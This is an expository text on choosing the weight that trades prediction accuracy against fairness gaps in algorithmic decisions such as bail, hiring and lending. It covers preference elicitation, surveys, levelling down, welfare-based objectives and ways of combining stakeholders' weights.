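Many people can say which of two programs they prefer but not how much better it is. Suppose a judge's λ is between 0 and 0.8. An analyst asks whether the judge would accept 4 extra points of error to cut the gap by 10 points. If the judge refuses, λ is below 0.4. If the judge would accept 2 points, λ is above 0.2. If the judge then refuses 3 points but accepts 2.5, λ is between 0.25 and 0.3. These four answers reduce the range to a sixteenth of its original width.

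In *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020) use the same idea to find λ and the weights on different kinds of mistake and different gaps. Their method has three steps.

1. The person compares imaginary programs that have the same error rates in every group. There are no gaps, so the answers depend only on how bad the person thinks each kind of mistake is.
2. One group gets the same prediction for everyone, and the programs differ only in how they treat the other group. The analyst then knows in advance which group has the higher rate, so each gap behaves like a simple difference and the answers reveal how much it counts.
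3. Every group but one gets random predictions. For each trial value of λ, the method works out the best error rates for the remaining group, and the person compares the results for different trial values. The results get steadily worse as the trial value moves away from the person's own λ, so each round of four comparisons can halve the range.

By their formula, the last step takes about 40 comparisons at the precision they used, or about 17 if the designer needs λ only to within 0.05. The full procedure takes hundreds. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a shorter version that a designer can use after settling everything except λ. It replaces the ratio questions of an earlier method with choices between pairs.

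The method assumes that the person already judges programs by a score of this form, with fixed weights and a linear penalty for each gap, and makes mistakes only when two programs are almost equally good. Hiranandani and colleagues tested it on simulated respondents that met these assumptions, using 100 random sets of weights for each combination of two to five outcomes and two to five groups. The method recovered the weights closely. When they used the recovered weights to rank 100 classifiers on each of four datasets, the ranking was almost perfect, and standard default weights did worse.

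These simulations show that the search works, but real people may not have such a score, and the method would still return a λ for them. The designer described earlier, who cares more about large gaps than small ones, would get a λ of 0.14 from questions about gaps of 15 to 20 points and 0.02 from questions about gaps below 5. The imaginary programs are also strange, and few people have carefully formed opinions about a court that flags one group carefully and another at random.

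*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test with people. Ten volunteers chose between pairs of programs for diagnosing cancer, shown as flow charts and bar charts of results for 100 patients. The researchers used the answers to find each person's weights on catching a cancer and on correctly clearing a healthy patient. They then asked each volunteer about fifteen more randomly chosen pairs. The weights predicted between 73% and 100% of these answers, depending on the person, and more than 85% for nine of the ten.

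The ten volunteers counted catching a cancer as between 1.8 and 31 times as important as clearing a healthy patient, so the chance of cancer at which they would flag someone ranged from 36% down to 3%. All of them knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, which supports asking people for choices instead of ratios.

The agreement figures are harder to interpret because the researchers had nothing to compare them with. Since everyone thought missed cancers were worse, a rule that always picks the program with fewer missed cancers might also have predicted many of the answers. The study also had no fairness measure. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the method to scores with squared terms, but its results with people match those of Ali and colleagues and concern the same simple score.

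### Putting a price on each harm

A court could instead convert error and the gap in false positive rates into money. Suppose it hears 10,000 defendants a year, half of them from group A, and half of group A would not reoffend. If a wrong prediction costs $5,000 on average, a point of error is 100 wrong predictions and costs $500,000. If group A's false positive rate is one point higher than group B's, the court flags 25 more people in group A who would not reoffend than it would at group B's rate. Suppose the court thinks this inequality adds $4,000 to the harm each of them suffers. A point of gap then costs $100,000, so λ is 100,000/500,000, or 0.2.

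The $4,000 must cover only the additional harm, because the error term already includes $5,000 for each wrong flag. If the analysts priced each of the 25 flags at the full $9,000, they would count the $5,000 twice. λ would then rise to 0.45, and the court would switch from the original bail program to the equalised one.

Even the correct weight on the gap applies only when the gap closes by preventing the wrong flags whose harm the court assessed. The equalised program prevents none of them, because it flags more harmless people in group B and spares nobody in group A. A court that can assess the harms should therefore consider adding them up directly, with whatever extra weight it thinks one group's harms deserve, and leaving the gap out of the objective.

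The choice of prices can introduce unfairness too. If the court values a day in jail by lost earnings, wrongly detaining a cleaner costs less than wrongly detaining a lawyer, and the program will make more of its mistakes on poorer defendants. Using the same price per day for everyone avoids this. The court could also leave out money and ask how many days of wrongful detention it would accept to prevent one violent crime.

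### Inferring weights from past decisions

An employer with years of hiring records could try to avoid these questions by finding the λ that best explains its past choices. In the threshold example, 80% of the employer's applicants are in group A and 20% are in group B. Suppose its records suggest that it interviewed people from group A if their chance of doing well was above 45%, but people from group B only if theirs was above 70%. Putting either figure into the threshold formulas gives λ = −0.08, which means the employer has been acting as if a wider gap were worth some loss of accuracy.

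A program trained with that weight would continue the discrimination and apply it more consistently than the managers did. An analyst who ruled out negative weights would get λ = 0, which would make the employer look merely indifferent to the gap.

An inferred λ of zero may not reflect anyone's values either. The managers may never have seen the gap, or they may have cared about it and had no better candidates to choose from. If they misjudged applicants' chances, an analyst with better estimates will mistake their errors for preferences. The analyst's estimates may also be poor, because the employer knows how well people did only if it hired them.

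Setting the weights from users' behaviour once a system is in use raises similar problems. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a company could run two classifiers on its website and use engagement to judge which one users prefer. But users can't respond to a gap they don't know about, and people whom the system treats badly may leave.

Past decisions are more useful for checking weights chosen by another method than for setting them. If an agency announces a λ of 0.3 but last year rejected a program that would have cut the gap by 10 points for one extra point of error, it acted as if λ were below 0.1. It should then explain whether it stands by the announced weight or the earlier decision.

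### What people choose in surveys

In several surveys, most people would give up some efficiency for a more equal distribution. The largest is *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance and advertises on Google. In San Diego County, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but only about 7% of applicants who came through the ads did. Depending on how the service bid for ads, reaching one Spanish speaker cost as much as reaching three or six English speakers.

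In one survey, 1,532 Americans compared pairs of advertising budgets and chose the one they preferred in each. Respondents generally chose to enrol fewer people in total so that more Spanish speakers would enrol. This preference held across age, gender, race and political party.

People's choices about how to split an advertising budget imply weights. In one version, spending the whole daily budget of about $400 on English advertisements would bring in 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish advertisements would bring in 7 and 13. Splitting it 80–20 in favour of English would bring in about 30 and 5. Someone who prefers the split to the all-English budget gives up 6 English speakers to gain 2 Spanish speakers, so they value one Spanish speaker at least as much as three English speakers.

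But no fixed weights make a split budget better than both extremes. Suppose an English speaker counts as 1 and a Spanish speaker as w. Moving the whole budget from English to Spanish loses 29 English speakers and gains 10 Spanish speakers, and moving part of it changes both numbers proportionally. The all-English budget is therefore best if w is below 2.9, and the all-Spanish budget if w is above 2.9. A respondent who prefers a split to either extreme must have a different objective. They may want Spanish speakers to make up 23% of enrolments and see little value in exceeding that.

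Other researchers have polled Americans about free rides to court. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) describes an imaginary district where half the residents are Black and half are white, and Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average. Rides help people keep their court dates and stay out of jail, but longer rides cost more. The vast majority of respondents would accept more people going to jail in exchange for more rides for Black residents, though they disagreed widely about how many. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that only 19% of 144 people polled about the same set-up preferred the policy that kept the most people out of jail.

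Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, seem to have found the opposite. They assigned 777 Americans to one of four scenarios and one of two sets of questions, so each figure below probably comes from about 100 people.

| Scenario | Favoured accuracy over fairness | Chose the most accurate and most biased option |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences | 80% | 45% |
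| Medical insurance | 78% | 45% |
| Mortgages | 75% | 43% |
| Hiring | 68% | 37% |

The results may differ because participants answered different questions. In the polls on food assistance and rides, the less efficient policy still helped people, and respondents could see the group that gained as disadvantaged. In the study by Bosri and colleagues, the less accurate system gave people the wrong prison sentence or insurance premium, and "bias" meant favouring people with brown hair over blondes, whom few people think of as victims of injustice. The researchers also described bias as "favouring" a group to avoid pushing participants towards the socially acceptable answer, and they warn that other wordings might produce different responses.

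Participants also tended to see unfair outcomes as failures of accuracy. Some who chose accuracy may therefore have thought they were choosing fairness too, in which case a λ based on their answers would be too low.

People's answers varied with the setting even when the wording stayed the same. When the choice was between fairness and protecting the privacy of people in the training data, 76% of participants put fairness first for hiring, but 60% put privacy first for mortgages. A court therefore can't use a weight from a survey about lending.

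*Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (2023) concludes that citizens generally judge public programs intuitively, without making explicit trade-offs, and that the way they receive information is likely to affect their judgements. A designer can test for this effect by asking the same question in two forms. For a court with 10,000 defendants, "86% accuracy or 84%" is the same comparison as "1,400 wrong predictions or 1,600". If someone accepts the loss of accuracy in the first form but refuses it in the second, their answers don't yet support any particular λ.

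### Letting people combine fairness measures

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), eighteen participants with no training in AI each spent about 95 minutes defining what would make a credit-rating system fair. A software tool let them choose existing measures, invent new ones, and combine several with weights or logical rules such as "and" and "or".

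The participants produced 47 criteria, eight of which combined existing measures. All eight joined the measures with "and" rather than weights, so the system had to pass every part. Some participants also set rules across their criteria, such as requiring two out of three to pass. Another 18 criteria can't be expressed as a gap between groups because they concern which facts the system may use, for instance that it should ignore gender or give credit history more influence than anything else.

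No fixed weights on the raw gaps can reproduce a rule that accepts any system passing at least two of three tests. Suppose a gap passes if it is at most 10 points. A system with gaps of 9, 9 and 40 points passes two tests, while one with gaps of 11, 11 and 0 passes only one. For a weighted sum to prefer the first system, the third gap's weight must be small compared with the other two. Because the rule treats all three gaps alike, the same must hold for each weight, which is impossible. A sum of step-shaped utilities can reproduce the rule if the designer gives each passed test one point and accepts any system with at least two points.

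However, the study is weak evidence that people reject weights. The researchers asked whether a system was fair and had participants set a limit for each criterion, which encourages pass-or-fail answers. If they had asked participants to choose the better of two systems that both failed, more might have weighed one measure against another.

In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) train a model on the prediction loss minus λ times a weighted sum of eight fairness measures. Each measure compares either individuals or groups, among either everyone or only people who have the predicted outcome, with or without correcting for existing differences between groups. Each is a ratio, and 1 means parity.

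In a case study on COMPAS data, researchers assumed that public safety advocates want similar treatment for defendants with similar records, and that civil rights organisations want equal average predictions across racial groups. They call these preferences "hypothetical but literature-informed". No real advocates or organisations supplied any weights, and studies with users are still to come. To choose each party's model, the researchers maximised that party's preferred measure while keeping accuracy within five points of an ordinary model's, so the parties never had to say how much accuracy they would give up.

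The case study does show how misleading weights can be without ranges.

| Weight on individual measure | Weight on group measure | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Rahman and colleagues call the middle row balanced. Public safety advocates do better in it than in the bottom row, but by only a quarter as much as they do in the top row. The civil rights organisations get 60% of the improvement available to them. Parties who agreed to equal weights because the weights sounded fair might not accept this result.

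### Whether people's judgements fit a sum

Kinney hoped to collect data on how well people's judgements about accuracy and fairness fit his model. No such study appears to have come out, and none of the studies above tests the additive form for accuracy and group fairness.

The study by Ali and colleagues comes closest in method, because it used some answers to find the weights and others to check them. But it covered only two kinds of correct prediction and did not test an alternative formula. The survey by Bosri and colleagues did ask participants to trade accuracy against fairness, and about a third of them in each scenario chose the second of four options, which had moderate bias and slightly incorrect results. If the four options were equally spaced, no linear score would put the second above both the first and the fourth. But the options had no numbers, so participants may have imagined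 a large drop in bias for a small loss of accuracy, which a linear score could easily favour.

A proper test would show people errors and gaps as numbers and have each person make enough choices to fit both a weighted sum and a formula with a product term. The researchers would then see which formula better predicts answers they had set aside. Some questions should offer coin tosses between programs, because the two formulas can rank programs identically when people know which one they would get.

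## Checking whether the chosen model makes groups worse off

Even a carefully chosen weight can lead to the choice of a program that is worse for every group than an alternative. Suppose a court is choosing between two programs. It hears equal numbers of defendants from groups A and B and scores each program by average error + λ × gap, where the gap is now the difference between the two groups' error rates.

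| Program | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20 points | 0.20 + 0.20λ |
| Second | 32% | 33% | 32.5% | 1 point | 0.325 + 0.01λ |

The second program makes more mistakes in both groups. In a court with 10,000 defendants, it makes 1,100 more wrong predictions about group A and 150 more about group B. It still has the better score when λ is above about 0.66.

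Neither program dominates the other on the two measures in the objective. Kinney's Pareto indifference, and the stronger conditions that make the weights positive, apply to imaginary evaluators who each care about only one measure. A designer can satisfy all of these conditions and still choose a program that is worse for the defendants in both groups.

### The share condition

Let p be group A's share of the population, and suppose A has the lower error. The gap is then B's error minus A's, so the score is

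(p − λ) × error in A + (1 − p + λ) × error in B

If λ is below p, both coefficients are positive and add up to 1, so the objective is a weighted average of the two groups' errors, with extra weight on group B. With groups of equal size and λ = 0.3, the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8, so a point of error in group B counts four times as much as a point in group A.

Once λ exceeds p, the coefficient on A's error is negative. The score then improves as group A's error rises, even if nobody in group B gains, until the gap closes. In the example p is 0.5, but the second program needs a λ of 0.66 to beat the first because it also harms group B. A program with 30% error in both groups would beat the first at any λ above 0.5.

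If the better-off group makes up 80% of the population, the limit on λ is 0.8, but if it makes up 20%, a λ of 0.25 is too high. A designer who doesn't know which group will be better off can keep λ below the smaller group's share. A λ of 1 is above the limit for any two groups, though it may sound neutral.

Similar limits apply to other gaps. For the gap in false positive rates, the limit is the share of all defendants who are harmless and belong to the group with the lower rate. In the bail court from the first section, harmless members of group B make up 40% of all defendants, so the equalised program, which merely flags more of them, is chosen only if λ is above 0.4.

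Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They are concerned with losses to a better-off group that aren't needed to help anyone else. If a clinic has a fixed number of scans and moves some from one group to another, the first group's loss makes the second group's gain possible. But if it equalises the share of cancers it detects by missing more of them in one group, nobody gains. They trace the problem to measuring fairness only by differences between groups, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default".

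### When the frontier includes levelling down

A weight above the limit doesn't always lead to a program that is worse for both groups, because the designer may have a better way to close the gap. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when this is so. Their frontier is the set of programs that are Pareto-optimal in A's error, B's error and the gap between them. A program can therefore be on the frontier even if another is more accurate for both groups, provided the less accurate program has a smaller gap. If the court has only the two programs in the table, both are on the frontier.

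The shape of the frontier depends on the inputs, the facts about a person that the program may use. Inputs are group-balanced if each group's best program gives that group no more error than the other group. They are group-skewed if one group has less error even under the program that is best for the other group. The court's inputs are group-skewed, because the first program is best for both groups and gives group A less error than the other group.

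With balanced inputs, group A has less error under A's best program, and group B has less under B's best, so the errors are equal somewhere between the two. The designer can reach parity by trading one group's accuracy for the other's, and the frontier contains no program that is needlessly worse for both, so even λ = 10 can't select one. With skewed inputs, A still has less error at B's best program, where this trade ends. To narrow the gap further, the designer has to raise both groups' errors, and A's faster than B's.

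In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026, Liang and colleagues conclude that fairness can justify less accuracy for both groups if and only if the inputs are skewed. "Justify" here means only that some designer who dislikes both errors and gaps could prefer that outcome, and they take no position on whether anyone should. The result also assumes that the designer can mix programs at random. A court choosing from a short list without mixing could end up levelling down even with balanced inputs.

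Skew can arise when a hospital keeps more accurate records for one group than for the other. Fallah and colleagues give an exact condition for inputs to be balanced in linear models. Suppose the unavoidable mean squared error is 1 in group A and 4 in group B. The inputs are balanced if using B's best model for group A would raise A's error by at least 3, so that it is no longer lower than B's. If the unavoidable error is the same in both groups, the inputs are always balanced.

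For the gap in overall error, a designer who can use a separate rule for each group has more reason to level down than one who must use the same rule for both. Each group can have its own best rule, so making predictions more accurate for one group doesn't require making them less accurate for the other. Liang and colleagues show that the worse-off group has its lowest possible error everywhere on the resulting frontier between accuracy and fairness, so narrowing the gap only harms the better-off group.

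Suppose the lowest possible error rates are those of the first program, 10% for group A and 30% for group B. With groups of equal size, the court would use the best rule for everyone at λ = 0.49, but at λ = 0.51 it would raise A's error to 30%, for example by reversing the best prediction for a randomly chosen quarter of group A. A court with 10,000 defendants would then make 1,000 more wrong predictions about group A and no fewer about group B. In Liang and colleagues' model, a regulator can do the same by adding noise to the information that a decision-maker receives about group A. A designer who can use group membership should therefore measure fairness by a gap that better decisions for the worse-off group can close, such as the gap in false negative rates, rather than by the gap in overall error.

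Liang and colleagues also prove that every program on the frontier is best, or ties for best, under some weighted sum of A's error, B's error and the gap between them. But all three weights have to vary to cover the whole frontier. The court's objective fixes the first two at the groups' population shares, so raising λ only moves the choice from the lowest average error towards parity. With balanced inputs, a designer who wants group B to have less error than group A, perhaps to make up for past treatment, may find that no λ selects the program they want.

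### Two healthcare datasets

Liang and colleagues applied these ideas to two sets of patient records. The first has 48,784 records from a hospital that used an algorithm to enrol patients in an intensive care programme. The task was to predict who would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year. The second has 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, and the task was to predict who would return to hospital after release.

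| Program | Error in each group |
|---|---|
| Chronic illness, best for Black patients | Black 4.2%, white 1.9% |
| Chronic illness, best for white patients | Black 4.9%, white 1.8% |
| Readmission, best for women | women 39.3%, men 39.4% |
| Readmission, best for men | women 39.3%, men 39.3% |

The first dataset is skewed, since white patients have less error under both programs, and a statistical test supported this. Liang and colleagues estimated the frontier for linear programs and found that, along most of it, both groups' errors rise as the gap between them falls. In the second dataset, fairness and accuracy almost never conflicted.

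The result for the first dataset partly reflects how error is measured. Very few patients have more than six chronic illnesses, so a model that predicts this for nobody has an error of only about 6% for Black patients and 2% for white patients. Making more mistakes about white patients would narrow the gap without getting any more sick Black patients into the programme. A better measure would be the share of very ill patients in each group that the model identifies.

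The hospital also had better options than levelling down. Auerbach and colleagues found that its existing algorithm could be much fairer without losing accuracy. Once a program is on the frontier, collecting more informative data about the worse-off group can help. Liang and colleagues point out that new data could turn a skewed set of inputs into a balanced one, which would remove any reason to make both groups worse off.

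### Whether any weight on fairness conflicts with welfare

Kaplow and Shavell (2000) argue in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* that a policymaker who gives any weight, however small, to a notion of fairness that doesn't derive from people's well-being will sometimes prefer a policy that makes everyone worse off. The share condition, by contrast, suggests that a small enough weight is safe.

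Their simpler argument concerns people in identical positions, such as drivers who are all equally likely to cause an accident or suffer one. If one liability rule is fairer but total well-being is higher under another, the fairer rule must be worse for every driver, because each rule affects all drivers alike.

Their second argument covers people in different positions and can be adapted to the court. Suppose each person would be equally well off under either of two bail programs, perhaps because the court fully compensates everyone it wrongly flags. One program has a 15-point gap in false positive rates and the other has none. A designer who puts positive weight on reducing the gap prefers the program without one. Now suppose the program with the gap is slightly cheaper to run, and the court shares the savings equally, at one cent per person. The designer still prefers the program without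 the gap, even though everyone would be better off with the other.

The legal scholar Howard Chang objected to two of Kaplow and Shavell's assumptions. One is consistency, which means that if X is clearly better than Y and Y than Z, then Z can't be clearly better than X. The other is continuity, which here means that a large unfairness can outweigh a small enough gain to everyone. Kaplow and Shavell reply that without continuity, a gain of a billionth of a cent per person would outweigh any amount of unfairness, and that such a weak fairness principle is hardly worth having. Chang's objection doesn't help a designer who uses a weighted sum, because a weighted sum with a fixed positive λ satisfies both assumptions.

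However, Kaplow and Shavell exempt concerns about how well-being is distributed. Their argument therefore applies to a court that would penalise a gap even if it affected nobody's life, but not to one that penalises the gap because it leaves one group with worse lives. Even when each group's error stands for its well-being, so that the error gap is a distributive concern, a λ above the limit still rewards making everyone worse off.

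Some people think equality matters enough to accept this. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division of money over one that paid somebody more and nobody less. But valuing equality for its own sake doesn't require a λ above the limit. Someone can hold that the court's second program is better in one respect, because it is more equal, but worse overall. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, levelling down conflicts with theories that value equality alongside other things, with prioritarianism, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, and with sufficientarianism, which holds that what matters is everyone having enough.

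They add that levelling down needlessly harms people in settings such as medicine and can stigmatise the group it is meant to help. They conclude that it can rarely be justified in practice, partly because developers don't collect the evidence needed to justify it.

One possible justification is that a more equal program will have better long-run effects. If defendants in group B stop cooperating with a court they see as biased, a program with more mistakes today might leave both groups better off in ten years. Kaplow and Shavell could accept this reason, since it concerns well-being, but the court would need evidence for it. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes research from 2018 which showed that adding fairness to a model doesn't guarantee lasting improvements even for the group it is supposed to help. For example, a bank might lend to more people in a disadvantaged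 group, and those who can't repay could end up with worse credit records.

More errors also may not make a group worse off at all. Suppose all 1,250 of the second program's extra mistakes are failures to flag defendants who reoffend. More defendants in both groups then stay out of jail, and the harm falls on the victims of their crimes. The table of error rates can't show who gains and who loses, so a designer who wants to apply the Pareto principle to people has to look at the effects of the predictions.

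### What happens to each group's outcomes

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) measure a group's welfare by how many of its members receive a positive prediction, such as approval for a loan. They study support vector machines, which separate positive from negative cases with a boundary, under a limit on the gap between groups. They prove that tightening the limit can leave both groups with fewer positive predictions. For instance, a bank might go from approving 50% of group A and 30% of group B to approving 40% and 28%. This would narrow the gap from 20 percentage points to 12, but fewer people in each group would be approved. They also found such cases in a standard dataset on income.

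Counting approvals is a crude measure of welfare, since a loan that someone can't repay may harm them. But the result shows that a designer can't assume a smaller gap in approvals helps either group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reaches a similar conclusion about admissions at a college that values both academic preparation and diversity. Several popular fairness criteria almost always lead to a class that is less prepared and less diverse than one the college could have admitted. One of these criteria would require the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission.

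Hu and Chen suggest examining a program by working out its implied welfare weights. They show that for any set of predictions, there are weights on individuals that would lead a planner to make the same choices, given the same number of positive decisions. A person's weight is inversely proportional to how much they would gain from a little more of the benefit. These weights can show that a bank is in effect valuing some applicants far more than others, but not that it is levelling down. The planner's budget always equals the number of approvals, so a bank that approves fewer people in both groups still gets a full set of positive weights.

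### Weighting groups or their welfare directly

The simplest way to rule out levelling down is to leave the gap out of the objective and put a positive weight on each group's error. A program that is worse for both groups then always has a worse score. Fallah and colleagues interpret these weights as the relative social harm of errors in each group. If group A is 90% of the population, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 treat every person's error equally, while weights of 0.5 each make the two groups' error rates count equally, despite their different sizes. With balanced inputs, varying these weights is enough to trace Liang and colleagues' whole frontier.

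A group's weight doesn't measure fairness, though. As the weight on group B's error rises, the gap between the groups' errors shrinks to zero and then may grow again in B's favour. As with λ, a designer who wants parity has to find the right weight by trial.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead, an approach they call "levelling up". A hospital might require its program to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group. If the program detects 90% in group A and 70% in group B, it has to detect more in group B, and missing more in group A wouldn't help meet the requirement. The hospital may have to call many more healthy people in group B for further tests, so someone still has to decide how high the minimum should be. Minimum rates also allow detection rates to differ between groups as long as every group meets the minimum.

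Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues for dropping most fairness measures in favour of people's welfare. He imagines a company whose algorithm passes over Black employees for promotion because it predicts they will have caring duties at home. If the predictions are right and the choices maximise profit, the algorithm isn't biased under the usual economic definition, but those employees still lose income and status.

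Equal decisions don't guarantee equal welfare either. In a simplified version of one of Kasy's examples, a job adds 1 to anyone's welfare, but members of group B start 0.3 lower than members of group A. Hiring the same share of each group leaves that difference in place. To equalise average welfare, the employer would need a hiring rate 30 percentage points higher for group B than for group A.

Kasy suggests maximising the average of v(Y), where Y is a person's welfare and v is a function that rises more slowly as welfare increases. If v is the square root, raising someone's welfare from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to v(Y), while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.24. Benefits to people who are badly off therefore count for more, but reducing someone's welfare never raises the average. The power means described earlier have the same property when their inputs are people's welfare.

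An analyst can estimate this average from the records of an algorithm already in use. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the analyst compares the later welfare of those who received a benefit with that of those who didn't, then uses the results to predict the effects of a new rule. This works only if the algorithm sometimes treated such people differently. If a court always detained defendants above a certain risk score, its records can't show how those defendants would have fared if released.

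The designer also has to decide whose welfare counts and how to measure it. For bail, counting only defendants would favour releasing everyone, so the court has to include possible victims and compare a night in jail with the harm of a crime. Kasy lists legal rights, resources, opportunities and satisfied preferences as possible measures of welfare, and programs can rank differently depending on which is used. A large part of the appeal of an error rate is that it is much easier to calculate than welfare.

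Even with perfect data on welfare, the average of v(Y) would not show how welfare is distributed between groups. Suppose half of a town's people have a welfare of 1 and half have 4. The average is the same whether the people at 1 come equally from both groups or all belong to group B. Many people would think the second case more unjust, and a group fairness measure would detect the difference.

Kasy allows the social welfare function to depend on race or gender, so a designer could subtract from it λ times the gap in average welfare between the groups. If we leave out v for simplicity, the coefficient on the better-off group's average welfare is then that group's population share minus λ, so λ has the same limit as the weight on the error gap.

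## Defending the weights before regulators and people who disagree

If a court asks several people how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, they will probably disagree. Suppose the court is choosing among three bail programs and scores each by error + λ × gap.

| Program | Error | Gap | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 15 points | below 0.3 |
| Compromise | 17% | 5 points | from 0.3 to 0.6 |
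| Equalised | 20% | 0 | above 0.6 |

The prosecutor wants λ to be 0.1, the judges want 0.2 and a civil rights group wants 0.9.

### Combining several people's weights

The average of the three weights is 0.4, which selects the compromise program. If the parties vote, the original program wins, because the prosecutor and the judges both prefer it to the other two.

When three parties vote by majority and there are only two measures, the party with the middle weight always gets its way. For any two programs on the frontier, people switch from preferring one to preferring the other at a single value of the weight λ. At least one other party is always on the same side of that value as the middle party, which gives the two of them a majority. With three measures, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one party cares only about error and ranks three programs X, Y, Z. A second cares only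 about the false positive gap and ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third cares only about the false negative gap and ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three parties then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

Averaging gives each group a reason to exaggerate. If the civil rights group claims that its λ is 2, the average rises to 0.77 and the equalised program wins. The same claim wouldn't affect the vote, but a vote also doesn't reflect how strongly the group feels.

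The average also depends on how the court words the question. It could have asked how large a cut in the gap would make up for one extra point of error. The same three parties would answer 10 points, 5 points and 1.1 points. The average is 5.4, which implies a λ of 0.19 and selects the original program. The middle answer selects the same program under either wording.

The parties are real people, so Harsanyi's theorem applies in its original form. If its premises hold, the court's objective must be a weighted sum of the three parties' scores. Any such sum with positive weights amounts to error + λ × gap for some λ between 0.1 and 0.9. The theorem doesn't determine how much each party should count, which is what the parties disagree about.

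The parties could also bargain. Nash's solution is to choose the program with the highest product of the parties' gains over what they would have if the talks failed. Suppose the court would then keep an old program with 24% error and a 15-point gap. The original program improves every party's score by 10 points, for a product of 1,000. The compromise improves the scores by 8, 9 and 16 points, for a product of 1,152, so it is chosen. But if the old program had 20% error and a 25-point gap, the products would be 840 for the original and 735 for the compromise, so the original would be chosen. The prosecutor would have less to gain from any of the new programs, so giving up part of that gain would reduce the product more.

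Rahman and colleagues suggest that stakeholders negotiate the weights, partly to counteract the developers' bias. The court should choose the method for combining the parties' weights before it collects them, because afterwards each party can work out which method favours it.

### Choosing without a single weight

Sometimes the parties don't need to agree on λ. If the civil rights group had said 0.28 instead of 0.9, all three would prefer the original program. If it had said 0.5, they could rule out the equalised program and would only have to decide whether λ is above 0.3. In a court with 10,000 defendants, that means deciding whether cutting the gap from 15 points to 5 is worth 300 more wrong predictions.

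A court can therefore narrow the choice to programs that are best at some λ between the stakeholders' lowest and highest weights. This is better than keeping only the programs that a stakeholder's own weight would select, because with the original three weights that rule eliminates the compromise and leaves the two programs that divide the parties most.

The court should also check whether the range still holds if the measurements are off. With an error of 17%, the compromise is best for weights from 0.3 to 0.6. If its true error is 17.5%, the range shrinks to between 0.35 and 0.5, and at 18% it disappears. A test on 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it can't establish such a range unless it measures the difference between programs more precisely than it measures each program's error.

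In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), an analyst draws many weights at random from the allowed range, ranks the options at each draw and records the share of draws in which each option takes each place. These shares are called rank acceptability indices. An option's central weight is the average of the weights that put it first. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes this standard method. If λ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the court gets these results.

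| Program | Ranked first | Ranked last | Central weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 62.5% | 0.20 |
| Compromise | 37.5% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Equalised | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.75 |

The central weights show the parties what they would have to believe to support each program. SMAA also gives a confidence factor, the chance that an option comes first at its own central weight. For a weighted sum, this factor is below 100% only if the analyst treats the measured scores as uncertain too.

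The shares in the table depend on how the analyst draws the weights, so they are not probabilities that a program is the right choice. For example, AIF360's weight c equals λ/(1 + λ). If the analyst draws c evenly over the same range, the original program comes first 37% of the time instead of 25%, and the equalised program 26% instead of 37.5%. The compromise never ranks last, however the analyst draws the weights from that range.

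Pelegrina and Pelissari's method, SMAA-Fair, gives fairer rankings more influence. It suits problems such as ranking employees for promotion, where people disagree about how much productivity or leadership should matter. One of its fairness measures compares the share of each group that reaches the top places. Suppose 60% of the draws produce a ranking with a fairness score of 0.5 and the other 40% produce one with a score of 1. If each draw counts in proportion to its ranking's score, the fairer ranking has 57% of the influence instead of 40%. In experiments on artificial and real data, the method put more members of protected groups in the top places.

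However, the strength of this adjustment is itself a weight on fairness. SMAA-Fair can help when people agree on how much fairness matters but disagree about the other criteria. In the bail case, the parties disagree about fairness, so the adjustment would favour one side.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

US law doesn't set a value for λ. Under disparate-impact doctrine, someone can challenge a policy that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes three steps in such a challenge. First, the plaintiff shows a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women. Then the firm shows that its policy serves a legitimate business need. Finally, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the need equally well with less disparity.

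This works like a constraint on accuracy, though people dispute how much loss to tolerate. Suppose a court allows one extra point of error. An alternative that adds 0.9 points of error and cuts the gap by 2 points would qualify, but a weighted sum would choose it only if λ were above 0.45. An alternative that adds 1.1 points of error and cuts the gap by 15 points would fail, even though a weighted sum would choose it at any λ above about 0.07.

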